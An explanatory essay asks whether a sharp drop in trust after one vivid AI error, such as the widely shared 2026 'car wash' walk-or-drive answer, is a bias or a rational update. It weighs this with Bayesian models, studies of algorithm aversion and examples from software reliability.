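# Is heavy loss of trust after a striking AI error rational or biased?

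## What the dispute is about

People who watch an AI system make one striking mistake often lose much of their trust in it, even if its record until then was good. Researchers who study how people take advice from machines disagree about whether this is a bias or a sensible response to evidence. In one such mistake, from February 2026, a user who wants to wash a car tells a language model that the car wash is 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The model recommends walking and gives sensible-sounding reasons (the distance is short, walking saves fuel), but the user has to drive because the car needs to be at the car wash.

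The question spread across social media, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, report that all four chat assistants in the original post gave the wrong answer. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, then put the question to 53 models using software from his company, Opper. On a single try, 42 gave the wrong answer, which was to walk. Over ten tries each, five models were right every time and 33 were never right. For comparison, the firm Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same two options, and 71.5% chose to drive. The wrong answer is therefore an easy-task error, meaning an AI failure on a task that most people would get right, although more than a quarter of the people got it wrong too.

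IBM Think's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* divides public reactions between sceptics, who saw proof that AI is not intelligent after all, and defenders, who blamed the wording of the question. Suppose someone has used an assistant for months for letters, recipes and spreadsheet formulas, with good results, and then sees this answer. Neither group addressed how far that person's trust should fall.

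### Trust, reliance and the kind of error

Trust is different from reliance. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a heavily cited 2004 review, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of using the system's output. Trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, because an operator may trust an automatic controller and still have no time to switch it on.

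Conversely, people sometimes have to rely on a system that they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. In an interview study, *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students thought their instructors and teaching assistants more credible than AI but went to the AI anyway, because asking a person had social drawbacks.

For Lee and See, trust rests on beliefs but is not itself a belief. The dispute about striking errors needs a narrower sense of trust, the belief that a system will perform well, because a belief can be checked against the facts. The relevant fact is the system's reliability, meaning how often it gives a correct or safe output on a stated kind of task. Lee and See call the match between trust and capability "calibration", and their examples include both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship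 *Royal Majesty* left a malfunctioning navigation system in charge for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. A user who drops the assistant after the car-wash answer may no longer believe it will perform well, or may believe roughly what they did before but have decided that the consequences of a bad answer would be too serious. An observer cannot tell which from the user's behaviour alone.

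An error's salience is also different from its severity. An error is salient if it is vivid, surprising or easy to recall, however often it occurs. The car-wash answer is extremely salient but does little harm, since anyone who follows it only walks 50 metres and feels foolish. A misplaced decimal point in a drug dose is easy to overlook but can kill someone.

The base rate, the overall frequency of errors in the relevant record, is a separate matter. People share a viral question because models failed it, so it is a poor guide to the base rate. Researchers who collect such questions have the same problem. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark of similar traps. They state that they designed it to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use.

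It is hard to decide what counts as "relevant" in that definition, though. Two hundred good letters are a long record of letter-writing, but they give little evidence of how well the AI gives practical advice when the user leaves an obvious requirement unstated. Someone could reasonably say that the car-wash answer is the first direct evidence of that.

### How much one error should count

Bayes' rule gives the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, and for this purpose its odds form is the convenient one. Let $U$ be the hypothesis that the system is unreliable, $R$ the hypothesis that it is reliable, and $E$ the error that the user has just seen. Then

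$$\frac{P(U \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid U)}{P(E \mid R)}.$$

The left side is the odds that the system is unreliable after the error. The first factor on the right is the odds before the error. The second, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the error is if the system is unreliable than if it is reliable. An error is diagnostic when this ratio is well above one.

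Suppose the user initially sees a 5% chance that the assistant is unreliable, which is odds of 1 to 19. If an unreliable assistant is ten times as likely to make the error as a reliable one, the odds become 10 to 19, and the probability of unreliability rises to about 34%. If both kinds of assistant make the error equally often, the error should not change the user's estimate.

The formula does not include salience, so a vivid error can have a high or a low likelihood ratio. The car-wash answer shows how the ratio can be low. Since no probability exceeds one, the likelihood ratio is at most $1/P(E \mid R)$. Suppose that 70% of the early-2026 models that were reliable on everyday requests would still have answered "walk". This figure is invented, but it is plausible given that 42 of 53 models failed. The ratio would then be at most about 1.4, so seeing one's own assistant fail would hardly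 help in telling a good assistant from a bad one. Learning that most assistants fail, however, might reasonably lower one's opinion of all of them.

The ratio for the same question can also change over time. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, told IBM Think that the example no longer works because models have since learned it. If she is right, a wrong answer today would be stronger evidence than it was in February 2026, and a right answer would be very weak evidence.

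Two hypotheses are a crude picture of reliability, which comes in degrees. The usual refinement is the beta-binomial model, which Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, describe as the common formal treatment of repeated right-or-wrong outcomes. It stores a belief as two counts, $a$ past successes and $b$ past failures. The counts need not be real. A user who has never touched the system can hold a belief that is worth a certain number of imagined trials. The expected reliability is

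$$\frac{a}{a+b},$$

and learning consists of adding one to $a$ after each success and one to $b$ after each failure.

A user whose belief is equivalent to having seen 19 successes and 1 failure starts with trust of 19/20, or 95%. If the assistant then makes an error, the failure count rises to 2 and trust falls to 19/21, or about 90.5%. With this way of counting, trust would fall to 50% only after 18 errors in a row, including the first.

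The size of the drop depends on how much experience the belief rests on. With 190 successes and 10 failures, trust also starts at 95%, and one more error lowers it only to 94.5%. By the same calculation, a user whose trust falls from 95% to 50% after a single error must have based the original 95% on little more than one trial. Some people's trust in a new product probably does rest on that little experience, but the trust of a user with months of good results does not, or should not.

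So a fall to 50% needs some further justification, which might lie in what the model leaves out. The model assumes that the system has a single fixed error rate on the tasks in question, that outcomes are independent given that rate, and that every error counts the same, whether it is a subtle slip in a tax calculation or advice to leave the car at home. It also covers only belief, not how good a system has to be before a person should act on its output.

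### Three views

According to the bias view, people lose so much trust because the error is vivid and they neglect base rates. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave the reaction its usual name in *Algorithm Aversion*. They illustrate it with a driver who excuses their own bad choice of route but loses confidence in a GPS that makes the same mistake. Their subtitle describes the reaction as erroneous, and their evidence is that people who had watched a statistical model err were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also watched it outperform a human forecaster.

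The diagnostic view holds that salient errors are good evidence of hidden unreliability, because a trustworthy system would hardly ever make them. On this view, the count of 19 successes and 1 error is the wrong summary of what the user knows, because the error reveals something that the successes concealed. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* offers some indirect support. Participants did not abandon an AI forecaster when they learned that it and a human had made the same error, and the study describes them as "quite rationally updating" their view of which was more competent. This shows that participants responded to the size of errors, but not that an odd error exposes a hidden fault.

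The precaution view is a defence of how people act after an error, not of what they believe about the AI's accuracy. On this view, strong distrust is good policy whatever the true error rate, because misplaced reliance does more harm than missed benefit. *Trust Us*, a paper that tries to reconcile competing definitions of trust, supplies a structure for this argument: a person weighs trust, as an attitude, against perceived risk, and then forms an intention to rely or not. Someone can therefore believe that the assistant is right 90.5% of the time and take its advice on restaurants, but refuse its advice on medicines.

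### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about which standard to use, since a user could meet one and fail another. One standard is whether the user ends up with the more accurate adviser. By that standard, abandoning a model that has just outperformed a human looks like a clear mistake. Proponents of the diagnostic view compare the user with an ideal observer who applies Bayes' rule correctly to stated assumptions, and they argue for assumptions under which one error can matter a great deal. Proponents of the precaution view judge a policy by its expected losses.

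It is not certain that trust collapses after a striking AI error. People overreact when they change a belief more than the ideal observer would, and underreact when they change it less. Biswas and colleagues cite earlier work as showing that a few visible errors reduce trust more than Bayesian updating would, yet in their own experiment, with 240 participants, people moved their beliefs about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribed. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants who had just seen an AI recommendation contradict something they were nearly sure of revised their estimates on 10.7% of the following tasks, compared with 22.0% otherwise. The lower rate may reflect discouragement, but such events were concentrated among people who seldom revised anyway, and the paper describes its controlled evidence as mixed.

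An error on an easy task might mean that a model lacks an ability, or only that it failed to use one it has. Chris Hay, an IBM engineer, told IBM Think that the models failing the car-wash question were typically small or had their extended "thinking" switched off. Size cannot be the full explanation, because Wunderlich, who ran every model on its default settings, lists GPT-5.2 and all but one of the Claude models he tried among those that never got it right. A single success is also hard to interpret. Perplexity's Sonar model passed the first run by arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the next ten runs it gave the same argument but concluded each time that the user should walk. Li and colleagues point out more generally that a model can answer "drive" merely because it favours the cautious option, without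 taking into account that the car has to be there.

The views also differ over whether machine errors are more systematic than human ones. When a friend gives this advice, the mistake comes from one person's distraction on one occasion. When 33 models fail ten times out of ten, and their wrong answers cite the same short distance and saved fuel, the errors are correlated, meaning they tend to occur together across copies, users or models. One observed failure may then indicate many unobserved ones, which would be a reason to judge it more harshly than the friend's mistake.

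Last, a mistaken loss of trust matters less if experience repairs it. In the worked example, the user needs 19 correct answers in a row to climb from 90.5% back to 95%, and a user who has stopped asking gets none. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* describes research that points to a milder form of this problem, in which a person keeps consulting the machine but overrides it, and neither changes their trust nor learns whether the machine was right.

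## The case that heavy trust loss is a bias

Proponents of the bias view accept that an error should lower trust somewhat, but they make two further claims. The first is that people give a vivid error more weight than the AI's overall record warrants, because of habits of judgment that psychologists described long before chatbots existed. The second is that people judge machines more harshly than humans who make the same mistakes. These claims need different evidence, and most of the experiments are about the second.

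### Why a vivid error might count for too much

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works because common things are easier to recall, but fame and drama also make things easier to recall. In one experiment, people heard a list of 19 famous names of one sex and 20 less famous names of the other, then said whether it contained more men or more women. Of 99 participants, 80 wrongly picked the sex with the famous names.

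The same habit could lead a user to overestimate how often an AI assistant makes mistakes. Suppose the assistant has given 200 answers, two of them wrong. The user remembers both errors, because they were absurd, but only eight of the correct answers. Judging from memory, the user would put the error rate at 2 in 10, when it is really 1 in 100.

Base-rate neglect is a different mistake, in which people judge a case by the evidence specific to it and ignore how common such cases are. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who names the right colour 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. Bayes' rule gives a 41% chance that it was, but people typically answer 80%. The chance is below half because wrong reports about the many green cabs would outnumber right reports about the few blue ones.

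In the earlier example, a user thought there was a 5% chance that the assistant was unreliable, then saw an error with a likelihood ratio of 10. The correct updated estimate was 34%. The months of good results affect that estimate only through the initial 5%. A user who ignores them in effect starts from even odds and ends at 10 to 1, or 91%.

Slovic (1993) argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* that trust is easier to lose than to gain, which he called the asymmetry principle. A failure is usually a definite incident, whereas good performance is a long stretch in which nothing happens. People also give bad news more weight and find its sources more credible. When Slovic asked 103 students how 45 invented news items about a local nuclear plant would affect their trust, the bad items had much more effect than the good ones.

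The counting model from the previous section can represent this. Suppose a user starts with a count of 19 successes and 1 failure, and counts each new failure as five. One error then lowers trust from 95% to 76%, and the user needs 95 correct answers in a row to return to 95%, compared with 19 if the error had counted once.

But anyone who starts with high trust should lose it faster than they gain it. In the same model without any extra weight on failures, a success raises trust from 95% by about 0.24 percentage points, and a failure lowers it by about 4.5, which is 19 times as much. Slovic's principle describes a bias only where the asymmetry is larger than this, and a finding that bad news moves people more than good news doesn't show that it is larger.

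### The forecasting experiments

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies with almost 2,400 participants. In three of them, participants played business school admissions officers. They saw real past students' application data (test scores, essay quality, work experience and so on) and predicted each student's eventual success as a percentile of the class. In the other two, participants ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. For each task, the researchers had built a statistical model that used the same information.

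In four of the studies, participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group watched the model make a series of practice forecasts, 15 about students or 10 about states, and saw the true result after each. Another group made the forecasts themselves and got the same feedback. A third did both and saw their own forecast, the model's and the true result side by side. The control group did no practice forecasts.

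Everyone then chose whose forecasts would determine their pay. In the first study, they were paid for ten forecasts, earning $1 for each one within five percentiles of the truth. In the airline studies, they were paid for a single forecast, earning $1 if it was perfect and 15 cents less for each rank of error. Most participants chose between the model and themselves, but those in the last study chose between the model and another participant.

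The model was the better choice throughout, since humans made 15–29% more error than it did in forecasts about students and 90–97% more in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Judging from the published test statistics, in the first study people who had seen both forecasters chose the model less often than people who had not seen the model, by roughly 40 percentage points. In the largest study the gap was about 15 points. Seeing a human's forecasts did not significantly reduce the tendency to choose the human, even though the human's errors were larger.

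People may have rejected the model simply because they wanted a chance at a perfect forecast. To check this, Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at participants in the largest study who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among these participants, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

Participants in the control group who bet on a human did not know how good the model was, but most people in the side-by-side group had seen evidence that it was better. In the larger airline study, the model's average miss was 4.4 ranks against 8.3 for the humans, and across the five studies 83% of the side-by-side group saw the model beat the human over the practice rounds. Even these participants chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in the smaller airline study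 that difference could have been chance.

### What kind of mistake this was

This is good evidence that people chose the worse adviser, but much weaker evidence that their trust, as opposed to their reliance, fell too far.

In the first study, the control group expected the model to come within five percentiles 47% of the time. People who had watched only the model expected 28%, and those who had watched both forecasters expected 37%. The true figure was about 18%, based on the average bonus the model would have earned. In the larger airline study, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, while people who had watched it expected 15 or 16. It ranked six perfectly. So participants who saw the model err made more accurate estimates than the control group, but their estimates were still much too high.

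The bias is that people lose confidence in a model more readily than in a human. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, but seeing a human perform lowered confidence in the human in only one. Something other than estimated accuracy also affected whether people relied on the model. In the first study, people who had watched both forecasters still expected the model to hit the target slightly more often than they would themselves (37% against 32%, on average). Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human.

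Participants may have lost trust in the model because they expected humans to improve and the model not to. They rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That expectation is reasonable in everyday life. For example, a driver who finds a road closed will avoid it the next day, while a GPS with an old map will keep routing through it.

The hope of improving does not explain the choices in these experiments well. Participants got no feedback during the paid rounds, so they could not learn from them, and the airline studies had only one paid forecast. Practice beforehand might have helped, but in the second study, where every participant practised, human forecasts missed by an average of 29.1 percentiles in practice and 28.6 when money was at stake. The model's missed by 22.6 both times. Participants could still have hoped to do better, and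 acting on that hope cost little. In the first study, betting on the human cost them about 40 cents on average.

The errors in these studies were also ordinary misses on a noisy forecasting problem, not striking ones. Availability is an unlikely explanation, because participants had just seen every result and had no reason to remember the model's misses better than their own larger ones. Neither availability nor base-rate neglect predicts by itself that people will treat a machine differently from a person. The experiments support the claim about harshness towards machines, but they provide little evidence for or against the claim about vividness.

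### Trust before any error

Many later writers cite the result as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that this misreads it, and their own experiments found the opposite. They measured "weight on advice", which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. All then received the same advice, 163 pounds, described as coming from either an algorithm or other participants. People moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other participants. The pattern held for forecasts of song rankings and of romantic attraction, though 119 researchers had predicted the reverse for attraction.

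Logg and colleagues also reused the airline task without the practice rounds. Of participants choosing between the model and themselves, 66% chose the model, compared with 88% of those choosing between the model and another participant. This gap suggests that some of what looks like aversion to algorithms is attachment to one's own judgment. That attachment can't fully explain the earlier studies, since seeing the model perform also made people less willing to choose it when the alternative was a stranger.

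These findings don't refute the bias view, but they suggest that people start with high, often unrealistically high, expectations of the machine rather than a prejudice against it. When expectations were too high, the loss of trust after an error is partly a correction, and an experiment that measures only the size of the loss can't separate the correction from the bias.

*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), a University of Cyprus study, also provides little evidence about how people react to an AI's mistakes. It paid 349 people 50 pence for each correct judgment of whether answers to five economics questions were right. Some participants were told the answers came from economists, others were told they came from AI chatbots, and a control group was told nothing about the source. The answers were identical, and the two labels made no significant difference.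 This counts against a general dislike of AI answers, though the experiment had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect. But participants got no feedback until the end, so they never saw a source fail.

Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviews economic experiments published since 2020 and concludes that people in them showed neither a general aversion to AI nor a general appreciation of it. In one study he cites, Filiz and colleagues (2021) found that people doing forecasting tasks became less averse to an algorithm as they learned from feedback how its performance compared with their own. So seeing an algorithm perform, and therefore err, doesn't always drive people away. In another, Ivanova-Stenzel (2025) found that participants underused human agents as well as AI ones, even when the agents were demonstrably better, which suggests they were reluctant to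 hand control to anyone.

Irlenbusch also describes the opposite failure, trusting algorithms too much. In prediction experiments by Chevrier and colleagues (2024), participants were more likely to follow bad advice from an algorithm than from a human, and earned less as a result. We would not expect this if people simply punished machines more than humans.

### One large error after accurate advice

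Two experiments on apologies come closer to the situation of someone whose assistant has just failed absurdly. According to *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, the consultancy OwnYourAI's summary of the research, participants took advice from either an AI or a human expert. The tasks were judging a person's weight and scoring a person's attractiveness. The adviser gave accurate estimates at first and then one that was badly wrong, and some advisers then apologised.

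After an error and an apology, the weight people gave to advice fell by 0.45 for the AI and by 0.34 for the human expert. This supports the claim that people forgive machines less. But the fall for the human expert was about three quarters as large, so most of the reaction is how people treat any adviser who makes a large and obvious mistake. The data did not support the researchers' prediction that confidence would also drop more for the AI. As in the forecasting studies, people's greater harshness towards the machine shows more clearly in what they do than in what they believe.

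In the weight task, people also resumed relying on the AI more readily when its apology blamed something external, such as a lack of similar images in its data, than when it blamed the AI's own limitations. Kim and Song's *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust* tested the same contrast with 193 people, who invested in a simulated stock market on an AI agent's advice. The study found that a machine-like agent restored trust better by blaming outside causes, while a human-like agent did so better by blaming itself.

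According to OwnYourAI's summary, people react this way because they assume an AI's competence is fixed. If so, their reaction is at least coherent. A person who admits a weakness may go on to fix it, but a fault in a machine that can't change will cause the same error again. The assumption fits a fixed statistical formula better than a chatbot that its developer keeps updating. Where the assumption is false, correcting it would do more good than telling people to pay attention to the AI's overall record.

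### What the bias would cost

In the experiments, losing trust cost participants only cents. Woods argues in *Robophobia*, a law-review article, that the same reaction causes deaths and wastes money when it shapes policy. He thinks people should judge a machine by whether it does the job better than the current method, not by whether it has flaws. Instead, he says, they tolerate enormous risks from one another and almost none from machines.

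Woods's main example is road traffic. About 40,000 people a year die on US roads, mostly without national news coverage. When one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in the Phoenix area in 2018, the story made news worldwide and Arizona's governor shut the programme down, although a human test driver was at the wheel and had failed to intervene. Crashes with human drivers killed 1,010 people in Arizona that year, and the governor announced no comparable change in policy. Woods connects this difference to vividness, because people pay more attention to sensational crash stories than to safety statistics, and heavy coverage amplifies fears they already have.

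Woods cites one estimate that self-driving cars would have to be 90% safer than human drivers before the public accepted them. If cars that were only 50% safer could replace every driver, rejecting them would mean about 20,000 avoidable deaths a year. He also points to medical studies in which patients preferred a human provider even after hearing that the machine was more effective, and would pay significantly more for the human.

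The argument about consequences is sound if the machine really is safer, because refusing it over one memorable failure then does harm. But the medical examples are a poor fit, because most of those patients had not seen a machine make a mistake. They may have disliked the idea of a machine from the start, or valued something about a human doctor besides accuracy.

The traffic examples have a different problem. They assume that the machine has the better safety record. Woods relies on Tesla's own figures, now several years old, of one crash per 3.34 million miles with its driver assistance on, compared with one per 492,000 miles for American driving as a whole. But drivers used the system mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer anyway.

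His Arizona comparison also sets one death against 1,010 without adjusting for how far each group had driven. American drivers cover very roughly 85 million miles for each road death, and Uber's test fleet had covered a few million in total. At the human rate, a fleet that drives three million miles has less than a 4% chance of a fatal crash. One death could not establish that the cars were more dangerous than human drivers, but it was a reason to suspect it, and the governor could take it seriously without neglecting any base rate.

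## The case that one error can reveal hidden unreliability

One death mattered in Arizona because nobody had much other evidence about the cars. Proponents of the diagnostic view think AI users are often in the same position, even after months of good results. They object that the counting model treats a system's failure rate as a single number that users gradually estimate from experience. A user may be unsure which of several very different kinds of system they have, and then one error can be strong evidence about which kind it is.

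### One failure, two kinds of system

Suppose an AI assistant is either sound, failing 1 routine task in 1,000, or flawed, failing 1 in 20. Before trying it, a user thinks there is a 95% chance that it is sound. This is a mixture model, in which the system belongs to one of several types with very different error rates. The user's expected failure rate is the average over the two types, 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5%, or about 0.35%.

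The assistant then fails on its first task. The likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.001, or 50, so the odds that the assistant is flawed rise from 1:19 to 50:19, or a probability of about 72%. The expected failure rate becomes 0.72 × 5% + 0.28 × 0.1%, or about 3.65%. Someone who asks 20 questions a week would have expected a bad answer roughly every three months before the failure, and should now expect one about every ten days.

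A user of the counting model who starts from the same expected failure rate, 0.345%, raises their estimate much less after one failure. If their initial belief has the weight of 100 uses, it is equivalent to 0.345 failures in 100 uses. Adding one real failure makes that 1.345 failures in 101 uses, or about 1.3%.

The two users differ because they were uncertain in different ways. For any prior belief about the failure rate $x$, with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the expected rate after one failure is

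$$\frac{E[x^2]}{E[x]} = m + \frac{v}{m}.$$

Both users have the same $m$, but the mixture user has a larger $v$ because they allowed for a small chance of a much worse system. So two people who trusted an assistant equally can react very differently to its first error, and both can be reasoning correctly.

This partly justifies a sharp reaction. In the mixture example, trust in the next answer falls only from 99.7% to 96.3%. The expected number of errors grows tenfold, which may well be a reason to stop using the assistant for some purposes, but the example doesn't justify a fall in trust to 50%.

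### What a good record is worth

In this model, each clean use multiplies the odds that the assistant is flawed by 0.95/0.999, or about 0.951, so it takes 78 clean uses to cancel one failure. If the failure comes after 200 clean uses, the chance that the assistant is flawed is only about 1 in 9,000, because a flawed assistant would almost certainly have failed sooner.

| What the user has seen | Mixture: chance of "flawed" | Mixture: expected failure rate | Counting: expected failure rate |
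|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| Failure on first use | 72% | 3.65% | 1.33% |
| 200 clean uses | 0.0002% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| 200 clean uses, then a failure | 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.45% |

The mixture model supports a strong reaction to an early error but only a very weak one to a late error, so it doesn't justify distrust in general. In the last row, where the error follows a long good record, the mixture user hardly reacts at all, while the counting user's expected failure rate nearly quadruples.

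Proponents of the diagnostic view can reply that the 200 earlier uses may not have tested for the flaw. Suppose a flawed assistant handles ordinary requests as well as a sound one does, and does worse only on requests that leave an obvious requirement unstated. If all 200 requests were ordinary, the clean record is no evidence about the flaw. After the first failure on a request with an unstated requirement, the chance that the assistant is flawed would then be 72%, the same as if the user had never tried it before. Even if 10 of the 200 requests had left an obvious requirement unstated, the chance would still be about 61%.

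Engineers who assess software have worried about this for decades. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's reliability depends on the environment it is used in, and can vary considerably from one user to another. Test results indicate how reliable a program will be in real use only if the test cases are statistically representative of that use.

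Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, models self-driving cars by giving each driving condition its own accident rate and treating the mix of conditions as a separate unknown. A car that has driven mostly on quiet roads can have an excellent average that becomes misleading once its owner moves to a city with heavy traffic. Popov suggests assessing each car by combining its own mix of conditions with the fleet's accident data for each condition. He could show this only on invented data, because the accident databases he looked at in the US, the UK and Germany lacked the necessary detail.

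Users of a general-purpose assistant have more difficulty recognising the conditions in which it is likely to fail. Heavy traffic is easy to recognise, but before February 2026 hardly anyone would have listed "questions in which the car has to come too" as a separate condition. Users often learn that such a condition exists by seeing the failure.

However, that reply supports only a limited loss of trust. If the failure is evidence about a narrow condition, it doesn't affect the assistant's record on ordinary requests, and this version of the model doesn't support a user's decision to stop trusting the assistant with letters.

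### When one breakdown settles the matter

Economists have studied an extreme case, known as conclusive bad news, in which a good system never fails at all. Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, model several players who each choose between a familiar machine with known costs and a new one that may be good or bad. Bad machines break down at a rate $\lambda_1$ and good ones at a lower rate $\lambda_0$. If the players think that the new machine is bad with probability $p$, a breakdown raises that probability to

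$$\frac{p\lambda_1}{p\lambda_1 + (1-p)\lambda_0}.$$

This is Bayes' rule again, and it gives the same 72% with the rates from the assistant example. But when $\lambda_0$ is zero, the result is 1 for any $p$ above zero, so one breakdown proves that the machine is bad, however long it has run and however confident the players were. If the players are optimistic enough to try the machine, their best joint policy is to use it until the first breakdown and then abandon it permanently.

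In the same model, each stretch without a breakdown makes the players slightly more confident. So if good machines never fail, correct reasoning also produces trust that grows gradually and collapses at once, a pattern Slovic described as a feature of human psychology. If good machines fail occasionally, the players may remain optimistic enough after a breakdown to continue.

Keller and Rady illustrate their model with lithium-ion batteries. Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350 after investigators suspected lithium-ion batteries of causing a series of fires on Boeing's 787. The model assumes that the new machines are either all good or all bad, so a breakdown of one player's machine is evidence about everyone else's.

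Some errors are nearly conclusive. If a pocket calculator gives 5 as the sum of 2 and 2, its owner should throw it away without consulting its record. Whether an AI error is like this depends heavily on how often a sound system would make it. Suppose the earlier user has had 200 relevant clean uses, and a flawed assistant still fails 1 time in 20. If a sound assistant makes this kind of error once in 1,000 uses, the chance that the user's assistant is flawed after the error is 1 in 9,000. That chance rises to about 8% if a sound assistant makes the error once in a million uses, and to about 99% if it does so once in a billion.

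No user could tell a failure rate of one in a million from one in a billion by experience. The third result also looks suspicious because one failure in 201 uses fits neither a system that fails once in a billion uses nor one that fails once in 20. A sensible user would start to consider a third type that fails perhaps once in 200. A model with only two types can produce near-certainty simply because it leaves out this moderate explanation.

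When the car-wash answer spread, it was far from conclusive evidence that a model was unreliable, because most of the leading models gave it. Someone who thought "no competent system would ever say this" was relying on a false premise.

### Abandoning a theory after a surprise

A user can apply Bayes' rule to shift belief among theories they already consider possible. The rule is less helpful to someone who had never considered that the assistant might be flawed and suddenly thinks their whole picture of it was wrong. Ortoleva (2012) gives a precise account of this experience in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*.

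In Ortoleva's model, a person has several theories in mind, with a weight on each, but uses only the most likely one. When news arrives, the person checks how probable it was under that theory. If the probability was above a threshold, they update by Bayes' rule as usual. If it was below, they return to the full set of theories, revise the weights in light of the news, and adopt the theory that now has the highest weight. Ortoleva gives the example of an investor who relies on one economic model until a financial crisis that was nearly impossible under that model, and who then looks for a different one.

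Suppose the assistant's user behaves like this, with a threshold of 1%. At first they assume that the assistant is sound and expect it to fail once in 1,000 uses. If it fails on first use, they reconsider, because the probability they gave that failure is below the threshold. "Flawed" now has a weight of 72%, so they assume that the assistant is flawed. Their expected failure rate rises from 0.1% to 5%, while the ideal observer's rises from 0.35% to 3.65%, so the user is too confident before the error and too pessimistic after it.

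If the failure comes after 200 relevant clean uses, the surprise also makes the user reconsider, but they keep "sound" because it still has by far the highest weight once they count the earlier record. Ortoleva's model therefore allows the user to overreact, but not to forget all the earlier evidence.

Ortoleva's model describes how people might behave, and that behaviour departs from Bayes' rule, so proponents of the bias view could fairly cite it as support. Ortoleva offers some reasons to excuse the behaviour, including that considering many theories takes effort and that simple theories sometimes predict better. Weinstein's *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (2012) goes further and defends it as nearly rational. The standard argument for Bayes' rule is that someone who breaks it will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Weinstein shows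 that a person who almost always follows the rule, and changes paradigm only rarely, is exposed to only small losses from such bets. His defence doesn't cover someone who changes paradigm each time they see a viral screenshot of an AI error.

Experiments suggest that many people do pick a single theory. In *Weighting Models*, Aina and Schneider (2025) found that when several models could explain the data, the most common rule was to give full weight to the one that fitted best. This is cruder than Ortoleva's rule, because the best-fitting model may not be the most probable one. After a failure on first use, "flawed" fits 50 times better than "sound", and this ratio would be the same even if only one assistant in a million were flawed. People who follow this rule therefore neglect the base rate, even if they cite hidden faults as their reason for losing trust.

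### Rare and severe failures

The argument so far counts all failures equally, but the diagnostic view also has an argument about failures that are rare and very harmful. A distribution of losses has a fat tail when rare, extreme losses make up a large share of the average. Suppose an assistant makes a trivial slip once in 100 uses, causing 1 unit of harm, and a disastrous error once in 10,000 uses, causing 10,000 units. The expected harm per use is 0.01 units from slips and 1 unit from disasters. A user has a 98% chance of getting through 200 uses without a disaster. Their experience would then reflect only the slips, which account for about 1% of the expected harm.

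Software can run reliably for a long time and still contain faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. They also mention the Bell telephone switches in the US, which reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

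A record of $n$ uses without a failure can exclude failure rates above about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. If the true failure rate is $p$ and uses are independent, the chance of no failures in $n$ uses is $(1-p)^n$. This is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small, and it falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication, provided that $n$ is above 30.

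By this rule, 200 uses without an error can rule out a failure rate above 1.5%, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000. Littlewood and Strigini give another measure of how little a clean record proves. An observer with no prior opinion who has seen a program run for some time without failing should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failing.

But users usually have some prior opinion, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much that can matter. In its example, a new X-ray contrast agent caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The old agent caused serious reactions in about 0.15% of patients. By the rule of three, the new agent's rate could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old one's. If doctors expected the new agent to be about as safe as the old one, and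 were 95% sure that it was less than five times as dangerous, the upper limit on its rate after those 167 patients would be 0.11%.

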